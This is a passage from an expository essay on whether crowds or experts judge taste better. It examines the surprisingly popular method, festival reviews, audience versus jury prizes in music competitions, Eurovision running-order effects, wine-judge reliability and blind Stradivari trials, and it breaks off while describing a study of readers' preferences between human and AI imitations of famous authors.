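They do this with an imaginary pair of questions. In their model of the Philadelphia question, two thirds of voters would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 20 out of 21 would say yes if it were. The voters know these figures but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital. Before using their private information, they all put the odds at 7 to 5 in favour of yes. In the model of the Columbia question, two thirds would say yes if Columbia were the capital and one sixth if it were not, and the starting odds are 2 to 1 against. The average predictions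 in the table follow from these figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Answer with more votes than predicted | No | Yes |

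The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so only the voters' predictions of the vote distinguish them. Each voter's prediction is an average of the two possible vote shares, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each situation is. For Philadelphia, the two possible shares for yes are 67% and 95%. The actual share is 67%, so yes must get fewer votes than every voter predicts.

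Across 490 questions on several subjects, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals it made 48% fewer.

In the test most relevant to the arts, Prelec and colleagues showed reproductions of 90 twentieth-century artworks to 20 graduate students who had never taken an art course and 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers. Everyone put each work into one of four price ranges and predicted how many people in each group would price it above $30,000. Fourteen of the professionals made guesses that tracked the market price to a statistically significant degree, but only five of the students did.

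Majority voting made even the professionals worse at spotting expensive works. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, which gave each of them a good reason to guess low, but a vote counts that shared reason once per person, as though 20 people had discovered it separately. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by accepting "expensive" even when only about 25% of the panel chose it, and it removed the students' bias too.

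These results concern price, though, and a work can be expensive because its maker is famous. Prelec and colleagues suggest that panels could use the method to judge artistic merit, but they did not test that.

The method cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. If the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. The method also needs informative predictions of how others will answer. When people find the prediction too hard and write 50%, the method moves back towards an ordinary majority vote. Something like this may have happened when online workers answered general knowledge questions. Their average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, and the method cut errors by only 14%. Voters can also cheat by predicting that few others will choose the answer they want to win.

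Judgments of taste may raise a further difficulty, because people may expect others to share their own taste. Niimi and Watanabe (2014), in *Do we know others' visual liking?*, asked people to rate objects such as cars and chairs and to predict how others would rate them. Participants' predictions leaned towards their own liking, and matched other people's average liking no better than their own ratings did. Suppose the same happens in a vote where 60% prefer poem A to poem B. If A's supporters predict 70% support for it and its opponents predict 30%, the average prediction is 54%. Poem A gets more votes than predicted and wins, as it would in an ordinary vote. The method overturns a majority only if people on average overestimate its size, which is less likely when the minority expects most others to share its view.

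### Predicting what a person will enjoy

All of these methods assume that there is a correct answer. There may be none to which of two films is better, but there is a fact about how much a particular person will enjoy each one. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether other people's opinions can help someone predict this.

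IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a summary from the business school where Müller-Trede worked, describes the two experiments. In one, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films. A week later, they watched the films and rated how much they enjoyed them. In both experiments, simple averages of other participants' judgments helped predict what a person would enjoy. The researchers suggest that 10 to 15 opinions can be enough if the group has the right mix of diversity and similarity to the person.

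The error formula helps explain how strangers can know something about your taste. Suppose you would enjoy a film at 60 points out of 100, but your forecast from the clip is typically off by 20 points. A large group's average forecast is 70, because the group likes this kind of film more than you do. That forecast is off by 10 points, half your typical error. If you know the genre so well that your typical error is 5 points, your own forecast is likely to be more accurate than the group's. This fits the advice in IESE Insight that almost any outside opinion helps with unfamiliar things, while people who know a thing well should listen to those with similar tastes.

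A crowd's average should serve people with typical tastes best, and how typical a person's taste is seems to be a fairly stable trait. Chen, Chang and colleagues found that people differ mainly in how similar their taste is to the average, and that people with unusual taste in images also tend to have unusual taste in sounds (*"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, 2022).

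A person can also average their own judgments to predict what someone else will like. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, asked people how much they liked something and what they thought the public would say. They found that averaging the two answers improved predictions of other people's enjoyment.

### Amateur and professional reviews

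Predicting enjoyment is useful to someone choosing a show, but a professional critic may be trying to judge the show's artistic merit. Welsh (2012), in *Expertise and the Wisdom of Crowds*, raises this possibility in a study of the 2011 Adelaide Fringe, an Australian arts festival that anyone may enter. He compared 365 reviews by 54 professionals with 1,436 reviews that 731 members of the public posted on a festival website, all on a scale of one to five stars.

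The amateurs gave 4.33 stars on average and the professionals 3.55. The median amateur rating was five stars, which makes it hard to tell a good show from an excellent one. For the 191 shows both groups reviewed, the correlation between their average ratings was only 0.32. Welsh points out that this figure may be low partly because few reviewers went to bad shows.

Professionals also agreed with one another more closely than amateurs did. Among shows with two to four reviews from the group being measured, two professional ratings of the same show differed by 0.56 stars on average, compared with 0.82 for amateurs. Amateurs who reviewed many shows gave lower ratings, closer to those of the professionals. Welsh suggests that experience gives people more shows to compare each new one with, as Hume would have expected. The professionals might have agreed more because they had better judgment or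 merely because they had similar training, and there was no outside measure of quality to show which.

Welsh advises festival-goers to follow the crowd when a show has many reviews and to give more weight to professionals and experienced amateurs when it has few. He found that no show with at least 6 reviews averaged below three stars, and none with at least 14 averaged below four. He takes this as evidence that popular shows are better. However, some of this pattern would appear even if all the shows were equally good, because averages vary more when there are fewer reviews. A show with one review can easily average one star if the reviewer was in a bad mood, but an average of 14 ratings will usually be close to the amateurs' overall average of 4.33.

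The high amateur ratings have a similar problem. Amateurs bought tickets for shows they expected to like, and Welsh suspects they mostly wrote reviews when they felt strongly. Professionals had less choice about what to see and had to review all of it. The 0.78-star difference between the groups could therefore come from their taste or from who saw and reviewed which shows.

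## Audiences and juries judging the same performers

Professionals and amateurs at the Adelaide Fringe saw different shows, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Music competitions with an audience prize don't have this problem, because the jury and the audience hear the same finalists. Asmat and colleagues collected results for 2,007 finalists in 370 editions of such competitions, held in 22 countries between 1979 and 2021. They describe the audiences as highly informed classical music enthusiasts, so the general public might choose differently.

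### How often audience and jury agree

The audience and the jury chose the same winner 38% of the time, about twice as often as chance. Each edition had 5.4 finalists on average, so an audience choosing at random would have matched the jury about 18% of the time. (The true chance figure is a little higher, because small finals raise the odds of a match by more than large finals lower them.) Kappa is therefore (0.38 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.24, which means audiences and juries reached roughly a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

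When the audience didn't pick the jury's winner, it usually picked another finalist the jury had ranked. The audience prize went to the jury's second choice 28% of the time and to its third choice 13% of the time. Finalists whom the jury left unranked made up 30% of the field but won only 14% of audience prizes.

Agreement varied a lot between instruments. The table compares the actual matches with chance, using averages calculated from the shares Asmat and colleagues report. The chance figures are minimums, for the reason given above. The table leaves out composition, which had only three editions.

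| Instrument | Editions | Finalists per edition | Matches expected by chance | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 100 | 6.3 | 16% | 27% |
| Strings | 71 | 5.5 | 18% | 37% |
| Chamber groups | 60 | 4.1 | 24% | 47% |
| Voice | 50 | 5.7 | 18% | 40% |
| Wind | 32 | 5.8 | 17% | 38% |
| Organ | 24 | 3.5 | 28% | 42% |
| Percussion | 17 | 3.7 | 27% | 47% |
| Conducting | 12 | 9.0 | 11% | 75% |

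The 75% for conducting comes from nine matches in 12 editions. With so few editions, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The piano figure comes from 100 editions and is only 11 points above chance. Agreement also ranged from 21% in Japan to 67% in Norway and Sweden, and Asmat and colleagues do not try to explain why.

The low figure for piano doesn't show that audiences judge pianists badly. Asmat and colleagues note that finalists are so close in ability that the same jury might rank them differently on another day. A second jury in the same hall might also have disagreed with the first fairly often. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between audience and jury is due to the audience's lack of training.

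### Women and home-country finalists

Excluding chamber groups and other mixed ensembles, women made up 39% of the finalists and won 37% of audience prizes but only 33% of first prizes. Musicians from the host country made up 19% of the finalists and won 21% of audience prizes but only 11% of first prizes.

Asmat and colleagues compared finalists while holding constant their past record, the instrument, the year and the competition. Women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to win first prize. Home-country finalists were about 8 points less likely to win it than foreign ones, a large penalty given that an average finalist had an 18% chance. Neither difference was statistically significant for the audience prize.

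However, the link may not be significant only because the estimate is imprecise. In the version with the most controls, women were 0.8 points less likely to win the audience prize, with a margin of error from roughly 4 points less likely to 3 points more likely. That range includes the jury's 4-point penalty, so the data do not clearly show that juries and audiences treated women differently. The evidence of a difference is stronger for home-country finalists. They were about 1 point more likely to win the audience prize, with a range from 6 points less likely to 8 points more likely, which just excludes the jury's penalty.

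The penalty for home-country finalists might reflect weaker playing rather than bias. Travel is expensive, so perhaps only the strongest musicians compete abroad. Asmat and colleagues reply that the earlier rounds should have eliminated weaker players, but some finalists can still be much stronger than others. If home-country finalists are weaker on average, an audience that gives them their full share of prizes is favouring them, which is possible because most people in the hall are usually from the host country. The results could therefore come from a jury biased against home-country finalists or from an audience biased towards them.

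Asmat and colleagues found some evidence against local loyalty. Finalists from neighbouring countries, or from countries that share the host's language, did no better with audiences than anyone else. In the Eurovision Song Contest, other researchers have found that both juries and the public favour culturally close countries. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because people may feel differently about a neighbour than about a compatriot.

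The jury's gender make-up explains little of the gap between male and female finalists. On juries without a woman, female finalists were about 21 points less likely than men to win first prize, compared with about 4 points on juries with at least one woman. But 91% of juries included a woman, so the 21-point figure comes from only about 26 juries. Having more women on the jury, or a woman as its president, made no measurable difference.

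WU Vienna's press release *Crowd wisdom* (2024) quotes Asmat as saying it is "justified to speak of gender and nationality bias in the expert juries." The paper's more cautious position seems right. It acknowledges that the data cannot cleanly separate bias from preference or support a causal claim.

*Assessing the Opinions of Experts and Non-Experts*, a short summary of work by Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, suggests two reasons why juries might be more biased than audiences. Jurors may have aims besides finding the best player, such as staying on good terms with one another or helping a particular musician's career. Juries are also small, so one or two people with strong opinions can decide the result, whereas a large audience averages such opinions out.

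Jury size can't explain the penalties, however. Strong opinions that differ from jury to jury make the results less predictable, but a penalty that persists over hundreds of competitions is a bias that juries share, and larger juries would not remove it.

### Which prize predicts later wins

Many young musicians enter one competition after another, so Asmat and colleagues could check whether prizewinners won again. They left out chamber groups, whose members change. About 41% of the remaining finalists reached the final of a later competition, which provided 1,345 results to analyse.

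Audience prize winners were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than other finalists to win first prize in a later final. First prize winners had no clear advantage. Asmat and colleagues conclude that audiences are as good as juries at spotting future winners, and possibly better.

The evidence supports the claim that audiences judge at least as well as juries, but not that they judge better. When the analysis includes both prizes, the audience prize is worth 4.4 points and first prize 4.1, which are almost the same. Only the audience prize estimate passes a lenient test of statistical significance (the 10% level), and it just passes because it is more precise.

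One figure in the discussion-paper version of the study looks wrong. In an analysis that includes the jury's rankings but leaves out the audience prize, first prize appears to lower the chance of a later win by 6.2 points. Many musicians win both prizes, and the audience prize is associated with later success, so leaving it out should raise the estimate for first prize from 4.1 points, its value when both prizes are included, to perhaps 6. A fall to −6.2 makes no arithmetical sense, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. If so, first prize predicted later wins in that analysis about as well as the audience prize did in the analysis that included both prizes.

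Another problem is that the best first prizewinners may be missing from later finals, because a musician who wins a major first prize may get an agent and a recording contract and never enter another competition. Asmat and colleagues could not rule this out. They found that second prizewinners were about 6 points more likely than lower-ranked finalists to reach a later final, while first prizewinners were no more likely to do so, as we would expect if some winners stop competing because they already have the career opportunities they wanted.

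The analysis tests only how well each prize predicts the choices of future juries, because juries also decide the later competitions. It doesn't cover concert careers, record sales, or whether people still listen to these musicians decades later. Juries should have an advantage in predicting later juries' choices because they share training and perhaps taste with those juries, yet the audiences did about as well.

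### Running order at Eurovision

Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, tested judges without having to decide which songs were good. In the contests they studied, the organisers drew lots for the running order, so it was unrelated to the songs' quality. If songs performed later did better, something other than quality was affecting the judges.

Most countries choose their Eurovision entry in a national final on television. Haan and colleagues compared 44 national finals in which a jury decided with 26 in which viewers voted by telephone. They put both the running order and the final ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means performing first or winning, and fitted a straight line:

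rank = α + β × (place in the running order)

Each scale always averages 0.5, so the line must pass through the midpoint, and β must equal 1 − 2α. If running order has no effect, α is 0.5 and β is 0. For telephone votes, α was 0.623 and β about −0.25. For juries, α was 0.532 and β about −0.06. In a final with 11 songs, performing last instead of first gained a song about 2.5 places with the public and 0.6 with a jury. If running order affected the public and the juries equally, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

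Jurors can often hear the songs before the show, which might explain their advantage. Haan and colleagues tested this using 17 other finals in which the public had already heard the songs in televised semi-finals. Running order affected the results at least as much, so extra listening does not seem to be the explanation.

The juries and the public judged different songs in different countries, which further weakens the comparison. Nine of the 26 telephone votes were British and eight of the 44 jury finals were Estonian, so national habits could account for some of the difference.

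It's also unclear how expert the juries were. Haan and colleagues describe them as experts, or at least as carefully selected people who knew their vote could be decisive. But from 1966, the rules of the main European contest required juries to be representative of the public, and from 1988 they barred people with an interest in the music industry. Running order affected those juries too. Between 1957 and 1997, a song near the end of a 20-song contest finished about 2.3 places higher than one near the beginning, although the first song did as well as the last.

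The juries' advantage in the national finals may come from attention rather than training, because jurors have to sit through every song, while viewers can switch on halfway through and still vote.

The advantage also shrinks when only the winners count. An earlier version of the study, Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra's *Expert Judgment versus Public Opinion* (2003), gives the winning songs' average position in the running order. If order had no effect, the average winner of an 11-song final would perform sixth. The average was about 7.4 when the public voted and 7.1 when a jury did. With so few winners, a gap of a third of a place could easily be chance. Running order clearly affected juries less than the public when they ranked the whole field, but there is no good evidence that this was also true when they chose the winner.

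The effect may not be a general feature of public voting either. *Making your mind up*, by the British Government Analysis Function, found no obvious order effect in Eurovision's public vote.

### Why indifference is not enough

The two studies could both be right, even though Asmat and colleagues favour the audience and Haan and colleagues the jury, because they looked at different faults. A jury could mark down home-country pianists and pay little attention to running order, while an audience did the reverse. Asmat and colleagues had no data on running order, so their audiences may well have favoured late performers, as the expert jury of the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels does.

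Asmat and colleagues compared a jury and an audience that heard the same performances, but gender and nationality are not randomly assigned, so the penalties might reflect real differences in playing. Haan and colleagues used a randomly determined factor, but their juries and their public judged different contests.

Both studies infer skill partly from indifference to irrelevant factors. This is weak evidence, because a good judge must also respond to quality. Picking the winner at random would be fair to women, home-country finalists and early performers, but it wouldn't identify who played best.

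Asmat and colleagues have some evidence that audiences respond to quality, because audiences agreed with juries more often than chance and their favourites won later competitions. Haan and colleagues have no such evidence for either the public or juries. They claim only that juries applied their standards, whatever those were, more consistently, and they acknowledge that the public might be better than today's experts at predicting what future experts will admire.

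### Choosing which plays to fund

Picking one winner from six excellent pianists is hard for anyone. Arts funders have a different task, because they can approve many projects and mainly need to separate the promising from the hopeless.

Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared the crowd's funding decisions with the judgments of a panel of national experts on proposals for theatre projects on Kickstarter, where members of the public pledge money to projects they want to see made. They chose theatre because experts and the public seemed likely to disagree about it.

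The crowd and the experts agreed to a significant extent. When they disagreed, it was usually because the crowd funded a project that the experts might have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no quantitative or qualitative differences in outcome between the funded projects that only the crowd supported and those that the experts also supported.

This suggests that many of the crowd's extra choices were not mistakes, at least by the measures Mollick and Nanda used. They argue that crowdfunding works best alongside expert funding, because each group can fund good projects that the other overlooks.

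Giving projects a second chance also lets more bad ones through, though. Suppose experts and the crowd each reject 30% of good projects and accept 20% of bad ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If approval from either is enough, only 9% of good projects go unfunded (0.3 × 0.3), but 36% of bad ones get funded (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). This rule works well when funding a bad play does little harm and missing a masterpiece is a great loss. It would be a poor way to license surgeons, because a bad surgeon can seriously harm patients.

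Mollick and Nanda's comparison of outcomes also covers only funded projects, so it can detect bad plays that the crowd funded but not excellent plays that it turned down. A play that the experts liked but the crowd did not fund may never reach the stage, which leaves no outcome to compare.

Kickstarter backers also differ from a concert audience in ways that might make them better or worse judges. They spend their own money, so they have a reason to read the proposal carefully. Many expect to see the play, so they resemble Aristotle's dinner guest. But some may be friends of the playwright who pledge out of friendship rather than because they think the play is promising.

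### Hearing a wrong note

It is easier to check whether a singer is in tune than whether a play was worth funding, because a computer can measure how far each note is from the correct pitch. Researchers can then compare listeners' ratings with a measurement that does not depend on anyone's taste.

People without musical training have absorbed the rules of melody from a lifetime of listening, even if they can't explain them. But they are less sensitive to pitch than trained musicians, and they are very inaccurate about their own singing. We expect them to notice when a stranger sings "Happy Birthday" badly, but to miss a note that is only slightly flat.

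An ear for wrong notes is much more useful for judging the first round of a television talent show, where performers differ widely in skill, than the final of an international piano competition. Asmat and colleagues cite Lisa McCormick's interviews with competition judges, none of whom thought technique mattered much in itself. Technical perfection is now so common among pianists that it no longer impresses juries. The finalists differ mainly in style and interpretation, and there is no objective way to measure which interpretation is best.

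## How reliable the experts are: wine, violins and music juries

An audience that disagrees with a jury is mistaken only if the jury was right. If the same jury would have picked someone else the next day, its verdict is weak evidence of who played best. Experts may contradict themselves at random, respond to something irrelevant such as a price, or insist on a distinction that nobody can perceive. Researchers have found signs of all three errors among wine judges, violinists and music juries. Adding more experts to a panel reduces only the random errors.

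### The same wine, scored three times

Wine judges are easy to test for consistency, because an organiser can pour the same wine twice without telling them. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reports such tests for each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted 30 wines, including three glasses poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

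About 10% of the wine judges gave three glasses of the same wine scores within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold.

This is random inconsistency, which the test can measure without a theory of what makes a wine good. It may arise because the previous wine can make the next one taste sharper, and because 30 wines are a lot to taste.

The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This fits the experience of Pucilowski, who ran the State Fair competition for 26 years. In *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019), he writes that faults are much easier to find than merits, and that he told his judges every year that giving a gold was the hardest thing they would do. So a crowd that enjoys a wine the experts found faulty is probably missing a real fault, while a crowd that passes over a gold medallist may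 only be disagreeing with one tasting.

### Price and prestige

Hodgson's judges were inconsistent in their own ratings, and trained and untrained drinkers also seem to disagree with each other. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings, at which 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew which wine was which. Each taster rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great.

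Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. The fitted model predicted that they would rate a wine 4 points lower on a 100-point scale than one that cost a tenth as much. For the 12% of tasters with some wine training, such as a sommelier course, it predicted that the more expensive wine would score 7 points higher.

There is fairly strong evidence that the two groups differ (p = 0.015), but weaker evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine, because their upward slope is significant only at the 10% level. Price and training together explain only about half a percent of the variation in ratings, so price is almost no help in predicting how much a particular person will like a particular bottle.

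Goldstein and colleagues also describe experiments in which Roman Weil gave people three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and asked which was different. The critic Robert Parker had rated one wine's vintage good and the other's bad, and one wine cost about ten times as much as the other. People picked the odd glass 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who picked it were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

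That last result is less damning than it sounds. If 12% of people could taste the difference and the rest guessed, about 41% would get the right answer. Roughly seven in ten of the correct answers would be lucky guesses from people with no reason to prefer either vintage. The few who could taste the difference might have had a clear preference that the guessers' answers obscured.

Price is still not a good criterion for judging tasters. Parker's ratings raise the price of Bordeaux, so experts who prefer expensive wine may partly be agreeing with another expert. People also liked the same wine more when they believed it cost more, according to research cited by Goldstein and colleagues.

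Wine judges are open to this kind of influence too. In an experiment Ashton published in 2014, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when he told them the wines were Californian, and rated Californian wines lower when he told them they came from New Jersey. If every judge on a panel sees the same irrelevant cue, such as a label, their ratings will tend to shift in the same direction.

### Old and new violins

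Many violinists believe that violins by Antonio Stradivari and other old Italian masters have qualities no new instrument can match, including a sound that carries further in a hall. The French acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz, the American violin maker Joseph Curtin and others have tested this belief in blind trials.

The first test took place in an Indianapolis hotel room. The Strad reported that 21 violinists, most of them experienced professionals, compared three new violins with two Stradivaris and a Guarneri. According to Curtin's *Stradivari in Paris*, the most popular violin was new and the least popular was a Stradivari.

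Critics replied that a great violin needs a concert hall, so the team organised a larger trial near Paris. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2014), ten well-known soloists tried twelve violins in two 75-minute sessions, one of them in a 300-seat hall. The soloists wore darkened goggles, and six of the ten chose a new violin to replace their own on an imaginary tour.

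The soloists also guessed whether particular violins were old or new, and did about as well as chance. Pacific Standard's *Study Casts Doubt on Superiority of Stradivarius Violins* gives 31 right guesses and 33 wrong, while Curtin gives 33 right and 31 wrong.

Listeners did no better. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), violin makers, musicians, critics and acousticians heard seven soloists, each of whom secretly played his or her own violin. The 39 listeners who guessed the age of all seven were right in 122 of 273 guesses, or 45%. Curtin adds that about 84% of the audience thought the first violin was new when it was old, and about 76% thought the second was old when it was new. A majority vote of these experienced listeners would have been wrong about both violins.

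In a later trial in New York, 82 listeners compared three new violins with three Stradivaris. They preferred the new ones and thought their sound carried better. This result calls for more caution than the guesses about age, because the organisers chose the new violins from 15 that makers submitted but took two of the three Stradivaris because they could get no others. The trial may therefore have compared excellent new violins with ordinary Stradivaris. Curtin also makes new violins for a living, although in Paris he looked after only the new instruments while a dealer guarded the old ones.

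*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* raises another objection, which is that listeners at a live test have to remember one violin while they hear the next, and nobody adjusts the instruments to be equally loud. In blind tests with recordings, where listeners could switch back and forth, Stradivaris came out ahead.

These objections leave open which violins sound better. They are a weaker defence of the belief that experts can hear a violin's age, because the Paris listeners did not have to compare two instruments, and the old violins they heard were ones soloists had chosen to perform on. There may be no general audible difference between old and new violins, so a lay crowd that couldn't hear one either should not be marked down for it.

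The soloists did readily separate violins they liked from violins they didn't, so they weren't judging at random. They were worse at predicting what the audience would hear. When they said which violin of a pair carried better, listeners in the hall agreed only about 70% of the time. Here the listeners, like Aristotle's dinner guest, have an advantage, because only someone sitting in the hall can tell how well a violin carries.

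### Luck, looks and musical careers

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels draws lots for its running order, as the Eurovision finals did, and two finalists perform on each of six nights. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions*, examined the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found strong evidence that running order, which is irrelevant to quality, biased the juries' rankings. Finalists who played later in the week ranked higher on average, and the second player each night did better than the first.

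Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this flaw to study careers. Pianists who rank high in Brussels are more successful afterwards, but that could be because the ranking helps them or because they are better pianists. The draw for playing order separates these explanations, because pianists who draw a late slot are no better on average than those who draw an early one. If the late players have better careers, the likely reason is that the late slot improved their ranking and the ranking helped them.

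Suppose late players finish two places higher on average and later make one more record each. Each higher place then adds half a record. This calculation assumes that a late slot helps a career only through the ranking, which would be false if, for example, more agents came to the hall on the last night. Ginsburgh and van Ours used data from eleven competitions and concluded that a better ranking improves a pianist's later success, whatever the pianist's ability.

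This weakens later success as an outcome measure, because a jury can appear to have spotted talent when it has partly created the success. Asmat and colleagues' comparison of audience and jury prizes has the same weakness, since either prize may influence the next jury.

Juries may also be influenced by what they see. In 2013 the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay published seven experiments in which people tried to identify the winners of music competitions. The Incidental Economist's *How we judge musical performances* quotes her conclusion that novices could pick the winners from silent video at high rates, and that professionals also relied on what they saw, although they said they valued sound most.

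If people watching silent video can pick the winner, the jury may have rewarded confident gestures and an expressive face, which would be irrelevant in a contest about sound. But a pianist with excellent control may also move differently, so the video may contain real evidence about the playing. Some juries may also think it right to reward stage presence, since a concert is partly something to watch.

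Tsay's result also makes the evidence from audience prizes harder to interpret, because some of the agreement between audiences and juries could come from both watching the same gestures, rather than from untrained people hearing what experts hear.

### Where expertise shows

Experts do better on narrower questions. In *A listening experiment comparing the timbre of two Stradivari with other violins* (2022), Rozzi, Voltini and Antonacci tested 34 professional violin makers and 36 students of violin making in Cremona. A violinist behind a curtain played part of a simple scale on a reference violin, then the same notes on another about six seconds later. The listeners rated how much more nasal, bright, open or pleasant the second violin sounded. Some pairs appeared twice, and some trials used the same violin both times, so the researchers could check each listener's consistency.

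Of the 70 listeners, 55 were more reliable than 95% of simulated people who answered at random. The other 15 were 4 professionals and 11 students. These numbers are small, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The reliable listeners also largely agreed with each other. Of the 55, 43 gave one Stradivari the top score for pleasantness, and only two gave it to a factory violin worth about 300 euros. The reference violin was also a Stradivari, but listeners mostly heard little difference between it and a violin from 1917 worth about 100,000 euros. So experts can hear consistent differences between particular violins, even if "old Italian" is a poor guide to which ones are better. Rozzi and colleagues speculate that a few exceptional instruments earned Stradivari a reputation that spread to all his others.

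Experts can also be consistent in their own judgments without agreeing with each other. Saitis, Giordano and colleagues (2012), in *Perceptual evaluation of violins*, asked 20 skilled players in dark sunglasses to rank eight violins from worst to best. Each player did this ten times, over two sessions several days apart. Two rankings by the same player usually correlated at between 0.5 and 0.8, while rankings by different players correlated at only 0.017 on average.

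These players had clear preferences, but the preferences differed from one player to the next. In a second experiment they tended to agree that a rich sound mattered, but not on which violins had it. In *Effect of Task Constraints on the Perceptual Evaluation of Violins*, Saitis and colleagues (2015) had violinists judge richness and dynamic range by playing only certain notes. Each player became more consistent as the task became more focused.

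Experts judge large differences more reliably. In a pilot test, Saitis and colleagues found that skilled players could consistently tell student violins from professional ones, so the researchers left student violins out of the experiment. The remaining eight violins were all good enough for a professional, much as the finalists in a piano competition are all strong players.

### When panels help

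In *Wine competitions are they a hoax*, a State Fair judge defends wine competitions in reply to Hodgson, saying that judges are certainly not infallible and that this is why competitions use panels.

How much a panel helps depends on how far its members agree. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of r across many wines, the average score of n judges has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

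If the scores of two single judges correlate at 0.3, we would expect the averages of two panels of four to correlate at 0.63, and those of two panels of ten at 0.81. So a competition can produce fairly stable results even if its judges are individually erratic.

Pooling rankings would help the violinists in Saitis's experiment much less. With r = 0.017, even a panel of 20 would have a reliability of about 0.26. Averaging reduces random errors around a shared standard, but these players didn't share one, so their average ranking would mostly depend on who was on the panel.

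A shared bias also raises the formula's estimate of reliability, because jurors who all mark up the last performer agree more closely with one another.

### The ceiling on agreement with experts

Random error in the experts' scores limits how well anyone else can match them. Even a crowd that knew exactly what the average expert would think of every wine would disagree with an actual panel whenever the panel made a random mistake.

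Psychologists use the attenuation formula, which the English psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, to work out the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the crowd × reliability of the experts)

The true correlation is the one we would see if neither side made random errors. Suppose it is 1, and that a large crowd has a reliability of 0.9 and the expert panel has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be only √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67. A researcher who expected a figure near 1 might wrongly conclude that the crowd had missed a third of what experts know.

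Researchers can also use the formula to estimate a true correlation from an observed one. Welsh found a correlation of only 0.32 between amateur and professional ratings at the Adelaide Fringe. If the amateurs' averages had a reliability of 0.6 and the professionals' 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.32 / √0.3, or about 0.58. These reliabilities are guesses, but they show that the true relationship could be fairly close even when the observed correlation is 0.32.

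A large crowd could agree with an expert panel more closely than a second expert panel would, because the second panel makes random errors of its own and the crowd may make fewer. In the example above, two expert panels would have a correlation of only 0.5 with each other, and the crowd's correlation with a panel could be higher.

The same is true when a jury picks a single winner. If each jury chose the best of five finalists 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, two juries would agree on the winner only 40% of the time (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²). An audience that always recognised the best pianist would match a jury 60% of the time. Real audiences matched the jury 38% of the time, about as often as a second jury would if real juries were this erratic. But nobody has measured how erratic real juries are. Researchers face the same difficulty when they check crowd labels on AI answers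 against expert annotators who disagree among themselves.

The attenuation formula assumes that the crowd's random errors are unrelated to the experts'. If a pianist's gestures impress both the audience and the jury, the two will agree more often than the formula predicts, even though neither has judged the sound any better. The formula also doesn't correct for bias. If juries consistently mark down home-country finalists, as Asmat and colleagues suspect, that penalty counts as part of the true expert verdict, and an audience that treats those finalists fairly will appear less accurate.

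## Fiction and poetry: where trained and untrained readers prefer different texts

Trained and untrained readers of fiction can disagree more sharply than the jury and audience at a piano competition, who often prefer different finalists but are choosing among excellent players. Given the same sets of passages, trained readers mostly choose those by human writers, while untrained readers lean towards those by an AI model. Comparisons of human and AI writing are useful for studying readers because researchers can produce many pairs of passages on the same subject and hide who wrote which.

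### Human and AI imitations of 50 authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and paid them $75 per passage to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages of up to 450 words with no time limit. The researchers gave the same instructions to three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and paired each human passage with one AI passage.

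They also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. They generated one passage per author and paired it with each of the three human imitations of that author, which gave another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers then acted as the trained readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written what. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the two was closer to it in style.

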